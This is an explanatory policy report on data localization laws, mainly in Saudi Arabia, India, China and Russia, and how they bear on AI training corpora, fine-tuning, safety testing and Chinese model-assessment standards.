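# Data localization laws and their effects on AI training data and model safety

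## What is a data localization law, and how could it affect an AI model?

A data localization law requires organizations to store or process data inside the country where they collected it, or restricts its export. Such laws cover bank records, health files, telecommunications data, maps, government archives and, in many countries, any information about an identifiable person. They can affect AI models because developers gather very large amounts of training data from many countries and process it in a small number of large data centers. Critics argue that the laws make training data less varied, make models harder to test, and encourage national models with their own safeguards. Few studies measure any of these effects directly.

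Scholars and officials disagree about what counts as data localization. *The nature, evolution and potential implications of data localisation measures* (Del Giovane, Ferencz and Lopez-Gonzalez, 2023), a paper for the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), counts only explicit requirements to store or process data within the country. Other definitions include any rule that hampers data export, even a tax on it. The broad definition suits a question about AI better, because a storage requirement and a transfer restriction can each prevent a developer in California from importing hospital scans.

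### From a local copy to a closed border

The loosest form is the local copy rule, which requires a copy of the data to stay in the country but allows other copies abroad. For example, the United Kingdom's Companies Act 2006 lets firms keep accounting records overseas as long as a copy stays in the UK. *Data Localization* (Medine, 2024), a Center for Global Development paper, calls this practice "mirroring". A developer abroad loses no data under such a rule, but the second set of servers adds cost.

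A conditional transfer rule allows data to be exported only if the exporter meets certain conditions, such as a contract, an assessment or an official approval. The best-known example is the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which lets personal data go to countries whose protection the European Commission has judged adequate, and elsewhere only under listed exceptions, such as the person's consent. Conditions can also concern the content of the data. Australia's health-records law, for example, lets the system's operator take records abroad if they contain no personal or identifying information. How much a conditional rule restricts exports depends on how hard it is to comply with. Some laws require the exporter to assess the legal system of each receiving country, and Medine thinks such burdens can amount to a prohibition in practice.

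The strictest data localization laws ban export, so that no copy of the data may leave the country, or ban foreign processing, so that all computing on the data must happen there. Saudi Arabia enacted a strict prohibition on transfers of personal data, then softened it in 2023. According to Del Giovane and colleagues, Indonesia's Regulation 71 of 2019 requires organizations to manage, process and store data in Indonesia unless the country lacks the storage technology. The two bans tend to overlap. The OECD points out that a complete ban on transfers forces local storage and processing, and that a general duty to store and process data locally means no data can be transferred abroad. *Restrictions to Cross-Border Data Flows*, a taxonomy from the Brussels think tank ECIPE, treats a full transfer ban as also excluding access from abroad. This matters for AI because a rule against foreign access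 stops an engineer in another country from logging in and working on the data where it is stored, which a rule against copying may still allow.

### Residency, privacy law and sovereignty

Companies that sell AI services advertise data residency, a commitment to keep a customer's data in a chosen country whether or not a law requires it. OpenAI expanded its offer to business customers in late 2025, according to its *Expanding data residency access to business customers worldwide* (2025). Under the terms described in OpenAI's *Data residency and inference residency for ChatGPT*, data residency covers only where content is stored. Running the model inside the region is a separate option for eligible customers.

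Privacy law and data localization overlap where a privacy statute limits transfers abroad, as the GDPR does. Most privacy law, however, applies to personal data whether or not it crosses a border, and localization laws often have little to do with privacy. Only 14% of the explicit localization measures that Del Giovane and colleagues found targeted personal data specifically, while business records, financial data, public-sector data and telecoms data each accounted for between 11% and 13%.

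Data sovereignty is a broader goal than data localization. *Sovereign AI* (Singh and Sengupta, 2025) uses the term to mean full control over data and the technology that stores and processes it. Localization alone does not provide that control, because a foreign company may own the data center. The American CLOUD Act lets investigators compel an American provider to hand over data wherever its servers are (Malikussaid and Sutiyo, 2025, *The Impact of the Russia-Ukraine Conflict on the Cloud Computing Risk Landscape*).

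### How many such laws exist, and why

*Global Trends in Digital Trade Policies and Practices* (Ferracane, González Ugarte and Rogaler, 2025) describes the Digital Trade Integration database, which provides the best current count of restrictions. More than a hundred practitioners and university researchers, most with strong ties to the countries they covered, compiled it mainly from official gazettes in 146 countries, and a central team checked their entries. For 2023 they recorded 309 restrictions: 141 conditional transfer regimes, 106 bans on transfer or requirements to process locally, 44 local storage requirements, and 18 requirements to use or build data centers or servers in the country. China had the most, with 18, followed by Indonesia with 11, Saudi Arabia with nine and India with eight. Fifteen countries had none. The database counts a rule for one sector the same as a general ban,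 and it may miss some measures because poorer countries do not always publish their laws online.

Narrower definitions produce lower counts. Del Giovane and colleagues found 96 explicit measures in 40 countries by early 2023, more than two-thirds of which required local storage and prohibited transfer. ITIF (2021), a Washington think tank that opposes localization, counted 67 measures in 35 countries in 2017 and 144 in 62 countries in 2021. These totals do not form a single series, but all three sources report growth.

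Governments say they want data localization laws to protect citizens' privacy, guarantee that police, tax inspectors and bank supervisors can reach records, keep sensitive information from foreign intelligence services, secure critical systems, and build a domestic data industry. Medine adds that landlocked Rwanda has relied on cables through Uganda and Tanzania and could lose access to its foreign-stored data if someone cut them. The stated reason may not be the real one. Del Giovane and colleagues warn that a government can cite cybersecurity while it shelters local firms.

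The main economic objection to data localization laws is their cost. In *Economic Implications of Data Regulation*, Andrenelli, Bekkers and colleagues (2026) simulated every economy requiring local storage and prohibiting data transfers in all sectors. GDP fell by 4.63% and exports by 8.49%. When every economy only required local storage, GDP rose by 0.04%, so nearly all the damage in the model comes from prohibiting transfers.

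The estimate of that damage calls for some caution. The model bases its increase in data-management costs on a business questionnaire. The questionnaire that Del Giovane and colleagues report, which the OECD ran jointly with the World Trade Organization, drew 85 full responses. Firms expected costs to rise by about 16% under a storage requirement and about 55% if the law also prohibited transfers. But 8% of respondents said the stricter rule would end their international operations, and the analysts entered those answers as a 500% cost increase. That assumption accounts for roughly 40 of the 55 percentage points.

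### Where regulated data enters a model's life

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes the stages in which developers build and run a general-purpose model. Regulated data can appear in nearly all of these stages.

Developers first assemble a training corpus, the text or other data from which the model learns. Much of it comes from the public web, and some comes from private archives that developers license. Corpus diversity is how widely this material is spread across languages, countries, subjects and kinds of source. Personal data gets in even when curators try to keep it out. Hong, Hutson and colleagues (*A Common Pool of Privacy Problems*, 2025) audited a public set of 12.8 billion captioned images that had been scraped from the web and already filtered. They found credit card and passport numbers. They also estimated that at least 136,000 images showed résumés and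 that the face-blurring tool had missed at least 100 million real faces.

*User Privacy and Large Language Models* (King, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) explains that the GDPR covers publicly available personal data, while California's privacy act exempts most of it. Localization laws probably affect records behind a hospital's or a bank's login more than open web pages, which readers abroad can already copy.

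Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training. The model processes billions or trillions of examples over weeks or months, on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialized chips. The result can serve as a base model for building other models. Developers need no new data during pretraining, but the chips must have access to the corpus, and few countries have enough chips. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, estimates that the United States has 75% of the world's AI computing power and China has 15%. For most other countries, including local data in a very large training run therefore likely means exporting it.

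A trained model may also transfer some of its training data. Hong and colleagues cite earlier work in which researchers extracted personal information that ChatGPT had memorized. So a developer who releases an open-weight model, whose trained parameters others can download, run and modify, could send regulated records across a border inside it.

In fine-tuning, developers train an existing model further on a smaller set of data to change its abilities or behavior. This data may be very sensitive, such as radiological images or users' conversations. King and colleagues read the privacy policies of six large American developers and concluded that all six appear to train on users' chats by default. Those chats can contain health and biometric information, and four of the six companies appear to include children's chats. Developers also hire people to label examples and rate answers, and showing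 a conversation to a rater in another country may count as a transfer. Federated training avoids some of these problems because several sites train one model together by exchanging model updates, while each keeps its raw data.

Developers alternate between fine-tuning a model and testing it. Safety testers send the model prompts, some of them adversarial, and judge its answers. A localization law would cover little in the prompts that testers invent, but it could cover patient records used to check medical advice and real conversations in which the model responded badly.

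A deployed model is part of a product, often with filters that block harmful requests or answers. Each prompt goes to whichever data center runs the model, so a doctor in Jakarta who pastes a patient's notes into a chatbot hosted in Oregon exports those notes to the United States.

Providers log what users do to improve the model and catch abuse. *Position* (2025), a paper on the privacy risks of language models, gives retention periods from 30 days to five years, depending on the provider and the user's settings, and King and colleagues found that some developers keep chats indefinitely. Storage rules can conflict with safety work. According to OpenAI's *Where your ChatGPT Business content is stored*, customers may store their content in a region outside the United States, but safety and abuse-monitoring data stay in the United States. A strict export ban that covered this data would prohibit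 that arrangement.

### Three claims and the links they need

One claim is that localization laws narrow training corpora. Singh and Sengupta write that excessively rigid measures restrict access to multilingual, multicultural and specialized datasets, but they assert this without measuring it. For the claim to be true:

- the law has to cover material that developers would otherwise train on, which company accounts mostly are not;
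- it has to stop that material from going abroad, which a local copy rule does not do;
- developers must lack a good substitute, such as open web pages in the same language, a lawful transfer or federated training;
- the missing material must have added languages, places or subjects that the rest of the corpus lacks.

Training data could narrow in the same way without a localization law. King and colleagues point to the growing number of websites that block the programs developers use to collect text, which leaves less text for training.

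These laws weaken safety evaluation only if several conditions hold. Testers or monitors must need data that the law protects, and the law must keep it from them, either by preventing copies or by barring access from abroad (which China's rules treat as a form of export). Testers inside the country, invented test data, or a test sent to where the records are must fail to fill the gap. The lost data must also be evidence that would have exposed real failures. The nearest support comes from computer security, where Del Giovane and colleagues report that localization hinders cloud companies from sharing data about threats. They interviewed 11 firms in three industries, all with global operations and so with an interest in free transfer. Localization could also help safety evaluation, since a local copy of a chatbot's logs might give a national regulator evidence that it would otherwise have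 to request from a foreign company.

The claim that localization enables sovereign models with different safeguards depends on the longest chain of causes. A sovereign model is one built with a government's backing, or as a national alternative to foreign models. Safeguards are the training, filters and monitoring meant to stop a model from causing harm. The law must first give domestic developers something that foreign rivals lack, whether exclusive data or a sheltered market. That advantage must then help lead to the models, and governments have many other motives for supporting them. CSET lists national interest, technological sovereignty and soft power, and control over sensitive data is only one part of technological sovereignty.

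The safeguards must also differ measurably. Researchers measure resistance to misuse by the attack success rate, the share of adversarial prompts that elicit the intended harmful answer. They need to measure political filtering (refusals, omissions or slanted answers that serve a state's rules or interests) separately, because a model could refuse to discuss a head of state and still explain how to build a weapon. A measured difference supports the claim only if national control caused it, and a small safety budget or a weakly protected foreign base model could cause the same difference.

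## What must stay in the country under Saudi and Indian law?

Saudi Arabia and India both let companies send most personal data abroad. Saudi law requires exporters to meet conditions first. India's new privacy statute will allow exports by default and let the government forbid some of them, but those provisions don't take effect until May 2027. The rules that require data to stay in the country are narrower and cover payment companies, banks and, in Saudi Arabia, some government systems.

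### Saudi Arabia's conditions on export

Saudi Arabia adopted its *Personal Data Protection Law* in 2021 and set the current conditions for exporting data in a March 2023 amendment. According to DataGuidance, the law took effect on 14 September 2023 and gave organizations a year to comply. It covers all processing of personal data in the kingdom and any processing abroad of data about people who live there. A foreign developer that processes their data must therefore follow the law even if it has no Saudi office, although collecting a fine from it could be hard.

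The Saudi Data and Artificial Intelligence Authority (SDAIA), which also writes much of the country's AI policy, supervises the law. Article 29 sets the basic terms for export, and an SDAIA regulation supplies the detail. SDAIA issued the current version on 1 September 2024. PwC's *Kingdom of Saudi Arabia Personal Data Protection Law Series* gives that day as its entry into force, while Digital Policy Alert's *Saudi Arabia* gives 14 September, when the year of grace ended. An exporter has to work through these steps:

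1. The transfer must serve a purpose that the law or the regulation lists. These include meeting an obligation to which the person is a party, running the company's ordinary operations, providing the person with a service, and scientific research.
2. The transfer must not harm national security or the kingdom's vital interests, and the exporter may send only the minimum data needed.
3. The receiving country or organization must protect the data at least as well as Saudi law does. Chambers' *Data Protection and Privacy 2025* (2025) explains that the authority must publish and maintain a list of those that qualify.
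4. If the destination is not on the list, the exporter can rely on a safeguard. Baker McKenzie's *Saudi Arabia updates Data Transfer Regulations* names two. Standard contractual clauses are a contract whose wording SDAIA has fixed and which exporter and recipient both sign. Binding common rules are a policy that a corporate group adopts for transfers among its own companies.
5. An exporter that relies on a safeguard, or that sends sensitive data abroad continuously or on a large scale, must first assess the risks of the transfer.

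Article 29 relaxes these conditions in emergencies, such as when a transfer is necessary to save someone's life. The regulation contains other exemptions. Saudi Gazette reported that it also has rules on losing an exemption and on onward transfers, in which the recipient passes the data to someone else.

None of these steps requires a server in the kingdom, so the statute allows transfers under certain conditions. King & Spalding's *International Personal Data Transfers Under Saudi Arabia's Data Protection Law* describes the statute and the GDPR as sharing many principles but differing in structure and emphasis. Unlike the GDPR, the Saudi statute has a list of purposes for transfers, which is applied in the first step, so a Saudi exporter must justify why the data leaves the country as well as how the recipient will protect it.

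A company that breaks the transfer rules risks a warning or a fine of up to five million riyals (about $1.3 million), which can be doubled for repeat offenders. The fine is small for a large AI developer. Losing access to Saudi customers, or to a Saudi partner that no longer wants the legal risk, would probably cost more.

Saudi Arabia's rules may soon change. Saudi regulators issued three draft consultations related to the data protection law in the months after March 2026, according to DGA Group's *Saudi Arabia's New Digital Economy* (2026).

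Some Saudi regulators set stricter rules. Under the central bank's Cyber Security Framework of 2017, financial firms should in principle use only cloud services located in the kingdom and need the central bank's explicit approval to use any located abroad. The National Cybersecurity Authority's Essential Cybersecurity Controls of 2018 required government bodies and operators of critical infrastructure to host their information in the kingdom, but the 2024 edition seems to leave that question to other regulators. A developer that wants a Saudi bank's chat logs may therefore need the central bank's permission even when the export meets every condition in Article 29.

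### The draft Global AI Hub Law

In April 2025 the Saudi telecoms regulator, the Communications, Space and Technology Commission, published a draft Global AI Hub Law that would let foreign governments and companies keep data in Saudi data centers under foreign law. Lawyers call such sites "data embassies" because the host country gives up some of its legal power over them.

The draft describes three kinds of hub. In a private hub, a foreign government would run a facility for its own use. In an extended hub, a commercial operator would run the facility and the foreign country's law would still apply. Reed Smith's *A new framework for data embassies* describes the virtual hub, in which a private provider would host customers' data under the rules of a designated foreign state.

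Saudi Arabia's Council of Ministers could end any of these arrangements to protect the kingdom's safety, national security or sovereignty, or if diplomatic relations with the foreign country ended. According to Pinsent Masons, the law would then continue to apply for at least 120 days so customers could move their data elsewhere. That could be a tight deadline for a company that had built its training operations around Saudi chips.

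As far as public reports show, the draft is still not law. CMS's *AI laws and regulation in Kingdom of Saudi Arabia* states that the government has not enacted it, and *The Data Sovereignty Paradox*, an Across Africa News blog post of 9 June 2026, described it as under review after the public consultation.

CMS's *Shaping the future of data sovereignty* interprets the draft law as an attempt to attract foreign investment in Saudi data centers. Another possible motive was access to advanced AI chips, which the United States restricted at the time. Analysts told Computer Weekly that embassy status could help the kingdom obtain them. But in May 2025, while the law was still a draft, Nvidia agreed to ship 18,000 advanced chips to Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund, so the kingdom evidently did not need the law to get them.

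If it passes, the law could let a foreign company train a model in Saudi Arabia on records from its home country without Saudi privacy law restricting it. The law could not override the home country's rules on exporting those records. An Indian payment company, for example, could not keep its records in a Riyadh hub, because India's central bank requires it to store them only in India.

### India's retreat from general localization

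India came close to a broad localization law. In 2018, a government committee led by retired judge B. N. Srikrishna drafted a bill that would have made companies keep at least one copy of personal data on a server in India. "Critical" personal data, a category the government would define later, could be processed only in India. The government's 2019 bill limited the local copy requirement to sensitive data, such as health and financial records, but kept the stricter rule for critical data. The government withdrew that bill in 2022.

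Technology companies fought India's 2018 proposal furiously, according to a news report carried by LexisNexis, and the statute that Parliament passed dropped many of the proposal's requirements. Malviya and Singh (2025) describe India's evolving position as an effort to protect personal data while allowing it to cross borders.

Section 16 of India's *Digital Personal Data Protection Act, 2023* allows the central government to restrict transfers to countries it names. Companies may send data anywhere else without a standard contract or official approval of the destination's privacy law. But the Act leaves stricter rules in place for particular sectors.

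Several exemptions matter to AI developers. The Act does not cover personal data that people have made public themselves, such as details in a blog post. Section 16 does not apply when an Indian company processes data about people outside India under a contract with a foreign client, which protects the country's outsourcing industry and presumably much of its data-labeling work. The Act also exempts processing that is necessary for research, archiving or statistics, if nobody uses the data to make a decision about a particular person and the work follows official standards.

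The Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology's *Digital Personal Data Protection Rules, 2025* brought localization back in a limited form. Rule 13 applies to "significant data fiduciaries", which are data holders designated by the government. In designating them, the government may consider how much data a company holds, how sensitive it is, and risks to elections, public order and national security. A committee will recommend types of personal data to restrict. Once the government specifies those types, the designated companies must keep that data, and traffic data about its flow, inside India. The rule would ban exporting this data, with no exception for transfers under a contract or with the customer's consent.

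The ban could be very broad or have no effect. India's government had not designated any company by December 2025, according to ELP's *Cross-border data transfers under the DPDP Act* (2025). It could later designate every large social network and restrict their users' messages, or designate a few companies and restrict only one kind of identity record.

Rule 15 covers all companies that export personal data. It permits transfers but lets the government set requirements for making the data available to a foreign state or to an entity under a foreign state's control. The power to blacklist countries comes from section 16 of the Act, although lawyers often describe Rule 15 as the blacklist, as Dhumal does in *The DPDP cross-border transfer rules aren't live yet* (2026). Rule 15 concerns who can access the data after export, which may matter more to a developer whose cloud provider has to obey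 foreign investigators.

### When the Indian rules take effect

The government brought the Act and Rules into force in stages, starting on 13 November 2025. Almost everything that affects exports takes effect in the last stage, eighteen months later.

| Rule | What it restricts | When it applies |
|---|---|---|
| Central bank's payment data directive | Storing payment data outside India | Since October 2018 |
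| Information technology rules of 2011 | Exporting sensitive personal data, such as health and financial details | Until the 2023 Act replaces them |
| Section 16 of the Act | Transfers to countries that the government names | From 13 May 2027 |
| Rule 15 | Making exported data available to foreign states | From 13 May 2027 |
| Rule 13 | Export of specified data by designated large companies | From 13 May 2027, once the government has chosen the companies and the data |

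In January 2026 the ministry proposed bringing some of these dates forward. Takshashila Institution's *MeitY considers reducing DPDPA compliance timelines* (2026) reports that officials told Meta, Google and other companies that they wanted the transfer rule and the localization committee to start immediately. This does not seem to have happened, since in September the Indian law firm King Stubb & Kasiva (2026) still expected the transfer provisions to take effect on 13 May 2027. That month Dhumal wrote that the government had published no list of restricted countries, and complained that lawyers were already rewriting contracts as if the rules applied.

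India may also lack a working regulator when the date arrives. The Data Protection Board, which will investigate violations and impose penalties, still had no chairperson or members on 14 November 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Six months on, Data Protection Board of India still without chairperson, members* (2026). The ministry had invited applications in May. Meanwhile, it has kept adjusting other parts of the regime, including through an order on consent for children and people with disabilities and on companies' data audits, described in India Briefing's *DPDP Order 2026 Clarifies Consent and Data Audit Requirements in India* (2026).

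India's older rules apply until May 2027 (Chambers, *Data Protection & Privacy 2025 Comparisons*, 2025). They allow a company to send sensitive data abroad if the recipient protects it to the same standard and either the person has consented or the transfer is necessary for a contract with that person.

### The central bank's payment rule

India's strictest export restriction, the Reserve Bank of India's *Storage of Payment System Data* (April 2018), is older than the Act. It gave payment companies six months to store all their payment data only in India. The order covers full transaction details, which include customers' names, phone numbers, account details and passwords under the Reserve Bank's later guidance. The order applies to every bank operating in India and to the vendors and intermediaries that payment companies hire.

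Companies may still process a payment abroad, but they must then bring the data back to India and delete the foreign copy within one business day or 24 hours, whichever comes first. If a customer later disputes a charge, staff abroad can retrieve the record from India, but they cannot keep a copy in case of a dispute. For cross-border payments, a copy of the Indian part of the transaction may stay abroad.

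Under the 24-hour limit, a bank could probably send a payment to a fraud-detection model in Singapore, get an answer and have the data deleted the same day, but a developer in Singapore could not build up a year of those payments as a training set. Even a short fine-tuning run finished within a day would probably fall outside the exception, which covers processing payments and related work such as settlement.

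### Conversations from Riyadh and Mumbai

Suppose a Canadian developer supplies a customer-service chatbot to an online furniture shop with customers in Riyadh and Mumbai, and wants to fine-tune its model in Canada on a year of those customers' conversations with the chatbot. The conversations contain names, addresses and complaints about late deliveries. Some customers have also typed in a card number or mentioned a back injury to explain a return.

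The developer and the shop first need a legal basis for training on the Riyadh conversations. Customers who asked about a delivery have not clearly agreed to help improve a chatbot, so the shop would be wise to ask for their consent. The transfer must also serve a listed purpose. Improving the shop's own customer service could count as part of its ordinary operations, but improving a general model that the developer sells to other companies is harder to defend.

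If Canada is not on SDAIA's list, the two companies can sign the standard clauses, assess the risks and remove details unnecessary for training, such as the customer's address in a delivery complaint. The developer would also have to check the rules on onward transfers before sending conversations to raters in a third country.

The Mumbai conversations are easier to export. Today the main restrictions cover sensitive details, such as the card numbers and the back injury, and the developer could satisfy the older rules by getting consent and ensuring equivalent protection. After May 2027 it could send the conversations to Canada without special clauses, unless the government had blacklisted Canada. The developer would also have to follow any requirements set under Rule 15. Those might affect even a private company if the government decides that a cloud provider subject to American court orders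 makes data available to a foreign state.

Consent may then be a bigger obstacle than the limits on sending data abroad. The Act requires consent to be specific and limited to the data necessary for a stated purpose. Helping with an order and training a model are different purposes, so the shop would need to name the training in its notice. It would also need a parent's verifiable consent for customers under 18. When a customer withdraws consent, the company must stop processing her data and erase it unless a law requires otherwise. The Act leaves earlier processing lawful, but it does not settle whether a company must retrain a model already trained on the conversation.

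The developer might claim the research exemption. Fine-tuning does not involve a decision about a particular customer, and the Act does not define research. If a commercial training run qualified, neither the consent requirement nor the export clause would apply. Indian regulators and courts have not yet decided whether one does, so a company relying on the exemption would take a considerable risk.

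Customer conversations would have to stay in India if the government designated the shop as a significant data fiduciary and put those conversations on the restricted list. If the shop ran its own payment service, the central bank's rule would require the transaction details in the chats to stay in India. It is less clear whether that rule covers a card number that a customer typed into an ordinary support message, and the simplest solution is to delete such numbers before training.

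The developer could also leave the conversations where they are and fine-tune in Riyadh and Mumbai. But when it brought the trained model home, it would also bring anything the model had memorized. Neither country's statute addresses whether exporting a model counts as exporting the personal data inside it. A cautious developer would remove personal details before fine-tuning, then test whether the model can reproduce any that remain.

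India's government has begun to encourage controlled data sharing for AI. In October 2026, one of its ministries launched a handbook on sharing data for AI training. *Govt rolls out data-sharing framework to boost AI training while protecting privacy* (Hindustan Times, 2026) presents the handbook as a way to support training without sacrificing privacy.

### Supervision, sovereignty and protectionism

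India's central bank said it introduced its payment rule because it wanted "unfettered supervisory access" to payment data, which it had found some companies were storing abroad. That aim is reasonable, but a copy in India would have achieved most of it. Banning the foreign copy requires a further reason, such as keeping the data from foreign authorities or hackers. The bank's guidance suggests it is concerned about foreign authorities, because companies need its approval before they share the data with an overseas regulator.

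The Office of the United States Trade Representative listed India's localization requirements in its 2019 report on foreign trade barriers and objected to the costs for foreign companies. In doing so, it was also defending some of the largest American companies. Under the central bank's rule, a company such as Visa or Mastercard, which ran its systems from data centers abroad, had to build new storage in India, while a domestic rival could often keep the storage it had. The rule therefore cost foreign companies more, whether or not the central bank intended it.

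The Indian government presents the 2025 Rules as good for both privacy and business. Its Press Information Bureau calls the new system "practical and innovation-friendly" and says the public consultation drew 6,915 comments. Policy analyst Aparajita Bharti told Rediff (2025) that the rules reflect geopolitics and worries about India's technological sovereignty. She predicted that global companies would resist localization that disrupted their operations.

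In Saudi Arabia, SDAIA says it aims to ensure that personal data gets suitable protection abroad. It also has a leading role in making the kingdom an AI hub, and according to DGA Group, recent policies include one on earning money from data. This gives the government an economic reason to keep valuable data in the country, but it does not show that the export conditions serve that purpose. The softening of the law in 2023 suggests that the government also values foreign investment.

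Indian critics have focused on the localization power in Rule 13. An opinion article in ThePrint (2025) called it surprising because the Act mentions only restrictions on transfers to particular countries. The Vidhi Centre for Legal Policy's *Cross-Border Data Transfers and Data Localization Mandate under the Data Protection Regime*, a comment on the draft Rules, argues that blocking whole types of data does little for security and departs from the Act's original focus on risky destinations.

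The Vidhi Centre also objected that it was unclear how the committee would choose which data to restrict. The final Rules require officials from the ministry to sit on the committee and allow officials from other ministries to join, but they still set no criteria for its recommendations.

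## What do China and Russia require of data and of the models trained on it?

China and Russia both require companies to store certain personal data domestically, but usually let them send a copy abroad under certain conditions. China also limits what a training corpus may contain and requires providers to test a model's answers before offering it to the public. Russia proposed in March 2026 to reserve its "sovereign" and "national" labels for models trained on Russian datasets, then dropped that condition. From March 2027, a model can earn either label if Russians control the developer, the model runs in Russian data centers, and it passes a check for compliance with Russian law and "traditional values".

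### Chinese law on storing and exporting data

Three laws govern data in China. The Cybersecurity Law, in force since June 2017, requires operators of "critical information infrastructure", in fields such as energy, transport, finance and public communications, to store in mainland China the personal information and "important data" they collect there. The Data Security Law, in force since September 2021, covers all kinds of data and ranks it by how much harm its loss or misuse could do. Important data is any data, personal or not, whose leak could endanger national security, the economy or public health. The Personal Information Protection Law, in force since November 2021, also applies to foreign companies that sell to people in China or analyze their behavior.

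The duty to store data in China falls on critical operators and on companies that handle information about more people than a threshold set by the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator. They may still export data if the CAC approves. None of these laws makes an ordinary company keep all its data in China, but the two laws of 2021 prohibit everyone from giving data held there to a foreign court or police force without official permission.

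A company that wants to export personal information has three routes under the Personal Information Protection Law:

- **Security assessment.** The exporter assesses its own plan, then applies to the CAC through a provincial office. Under the CAC's assessment measures of 2022, officials look at whether the transfer is necessary, how much data it involves, how sensitive the data is, and what the law of the receiving country allows. They normally have 45 working days to decide after accepting the application.
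- **Standard contract.** The exporter and the recipient sign a contract whose wording the CAC has fixed. The exporter files it with the provincial office within ten working days of its taking effect, together with an assessment of the risks to the people concerned.
- **Certification.** An accredited body examines the exporter's practices and issues a certificate. The CAC and the market regulator issued detailed measures for this route in October 2025, and they took effect on 1 January 2026.

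The legal route for sending personal data out of China depends mainly on how many people the data describes. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) relaxed the thresholds on 22 March 2024 in its Provisions on Promoting and Regulating Cross-Border Data Flows. The count of people restarts on 1 January each year.

| What a company exports in a year | What it needs |
|---|---|
| Ordinary personal information about fewer than 100,000 people | None of the three routes |
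| Ordinary personal information about 100,000 to 1 million people | Standard contract or certification |
| Ordinary personal information about 1 million people or more | Security assessment |
| Sensitive personal information about fewer than 10,000 people | Standard contract or certification |
| Sensitive personal information about 10,000 people or more | Security assessment |
| Important data in any amount | Security assessment |

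Critical operators need an assessment however many people's information they export. For other companies, the change raised the threshold for ordinary information from 100,000 people to one million. The old rules also required an assessment for any export by a company that handled information about more than a million people. The threshold for sensitive information stayed at 10,000 people, although the old rules counted exports from the start of the previous year. The CAC's rules on standard contracts forbid companies to split an export into smaller batches to avoid an assessment.

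The 2024 provisions also clarified what counts as important data, which companies had struggled to identify because the definition is so wide. Companies now have to treat data as important for export purposes only if the authorities have told them it is or have published a description that covers it.

China exempts several kinds of data export from all of these routes. A company can send a guest's name to a foreign hotel to complete a booking, or staff records to a foreign parent company under lawful employment rules. It can also bring foreign people's data into China, process it there and send it back, as long as it adds no Chinese personal information or important data. That last exemption should help firms that label training data for foreign clients, much as India's exemption for outsourced work does.

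Suppose the furniture shop from Riyadh and Mumbai also has 60,000 customers in Shanghai, and its Canadian chatbot supplier wants a year of their conversations. The shop could export the ordinary conversations without a standard contract or certification. If 3,000 customers had typed in a bank account number or described an injury, those conversations would contain sensitive information, and the shop would need one or the other to send them. It could avoid this requirement by deleting those details first. In either case, it would have to tell customers about the transfer, assess the risks and, where it relies on consent, ask for separate consent to the export.

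The operator of a general chatbot with several million Chinese users would need the CAC's approval to export a year of their chats. It would also need approval to let a team in Toronto read those chats on servers in Shanghai, since China counts access from abroad as export.

China's free trade zones can set their own lists of data that must go through one of the three routes, and companies registered there can export the rest freely. Beijing's first list, published in 2024, covered AI training data along with industries such as cars and medicines. Officials can use these lists to loosen or tighten controls on training data exports in one city without changing national law.

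China's legislature amended the Cybersecurity Law in October 2025, effective 1 January 2026. The amendment raised penalties but left the three export routes in place. It also added an article on AI, in which the state promises to support training data resources and computing power and to strengthen ethical rules and risk monitoring.

### What a Chinese training corpus may contain

The export laws apply to any company that holds data. Separate rules on generative AI govern the contents of a training corpus. The CAC and six other agencies issued the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services in July 2023, which took effect on 15 August. The measures cover services that generate text, images, audio or video for the public in mainland China. They do not apply to a company that builds a model for its own research or offers it only abroad.

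Article 7 of the Interim Measures requires providers to use data and base models from lawful sources, respect intellectual property, and have consent or another legal ground for using personal information. Providers must also take effective steps to make training data more truthful, accurate, objective and diverse. The agencies' April 2023 draft had required providers to guarantee those qualities, but no developer could have guaranteed the truth of a corpus scraped from the web.

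The figures come from *Basic Security Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Service* (TC260-003), a technical document that China's cybersecurity standards committee published in February 2024. Regulators use it to judge applications from providers, though it is not a law. A national standard on the same subject, GB/T 45654-2025, took effect on 1 November 2025.

Under the 2024 document, providers should check a source before collecting from it, and should not collect from it if more than 5% of its content is "illegal or unhealthy" information. They should check the material again after collection and exclude any source that fails from training. "Illegal or unhealthy" information covers political speech, such as content that harms the nation's honor or undermines its policy on religion, but also pornography, gambling, incitement to terrorism, and sensational headlines.

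Applying a percentage limit to a whole source can remove a lot of acceptable text. If 6% of the posts on a discussion forum break the rules, the provider loses the other 94% as well. Forums where people argue about Chinese politics would probably fail more often than recipe sites or physics journals, so the rule could disproportionately reduce the training data on that subject. The document provides no evidence on whether this has happened.

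The same document also promotes diversity by calling for several sources for each language and each type of material, such as text or images. Providers that use foreign sources should combine them "reasonably" with domestic ones. The document sets no ratio, so it neither caps foreign text nor sets a minimum for Chinese text. A developer could follow this rule with a mostly English corpus if it included a sensible amount of domestic material.

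A training corpus may not include any information that Chinese cybersecurity law requires companies to block. The rule refers to information and does not name websites, but a cautious developer might still exclude every site that China's national filter blocks, because proving that a particular page was acceptable would take more work than leaving it out.

Providers must also be able to trace their data's sources. They need the license for open data, a contract for purchased data, and a collection record for data they gathered themselves. They should not collect data from a website whose operator has clearly refused, for example through robots.txt, the file that lists pages automated programs should avoid. Training on users' conversations requires the users' authorization, and the option to refuse should be no more than four clicks from the main screen.

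The 2024 document also required any company offering a service based on someone else's base model to use one registered with the authorities. This ruled out building a public chatbot on an unregistered foreign model, even one that anyone could download for free.

### How Chinese providers test a corpus and a model

Providers whose services can influence public opinion or mobilize people must pass a security assessment and register before they launch. In practice this covers most public chatbots. According to the CAC, 302 generative AI services had registered by the end of 2024, 238 of them that year. An app that only connects to a registered model goes through a lighter procedure with a local office.

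The TC260-003 assessment requires people to read a random sample of at least 4,000 items from the corpus. At least 96% must be acceptable, so a sample of 4,000 can include up to 160 bad items. Software then checks a sample of at least 10% of the corpus using keywords and automatic classifiers, and at least 98% must pass.

To test the model's answers, the provider writes a bank of at least 2,000 questions covering 31 risks. Eight are violations of "core socialist values", including subversion of state power, separatism, terrorism, violence and obscenity. Nine concern discrimination, for example by ethnicity, sex or health. The others include leaking trade secrets, infringing privacy, and giving inaccurate answers in fields such as medicine. Evaluators draw at least 1,000 questions from the bank, and at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable.

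Two more question banks measure refusals:

- One contains at least 500 questions that the model should refuse. Testers draw at least 300, and the model must refuse at least 95% of them.
- The other contains at least 500 questions that the model should answer. Testers again draw at least 300, and the model may refuse no more than 5%, or 15 questions out of 300.

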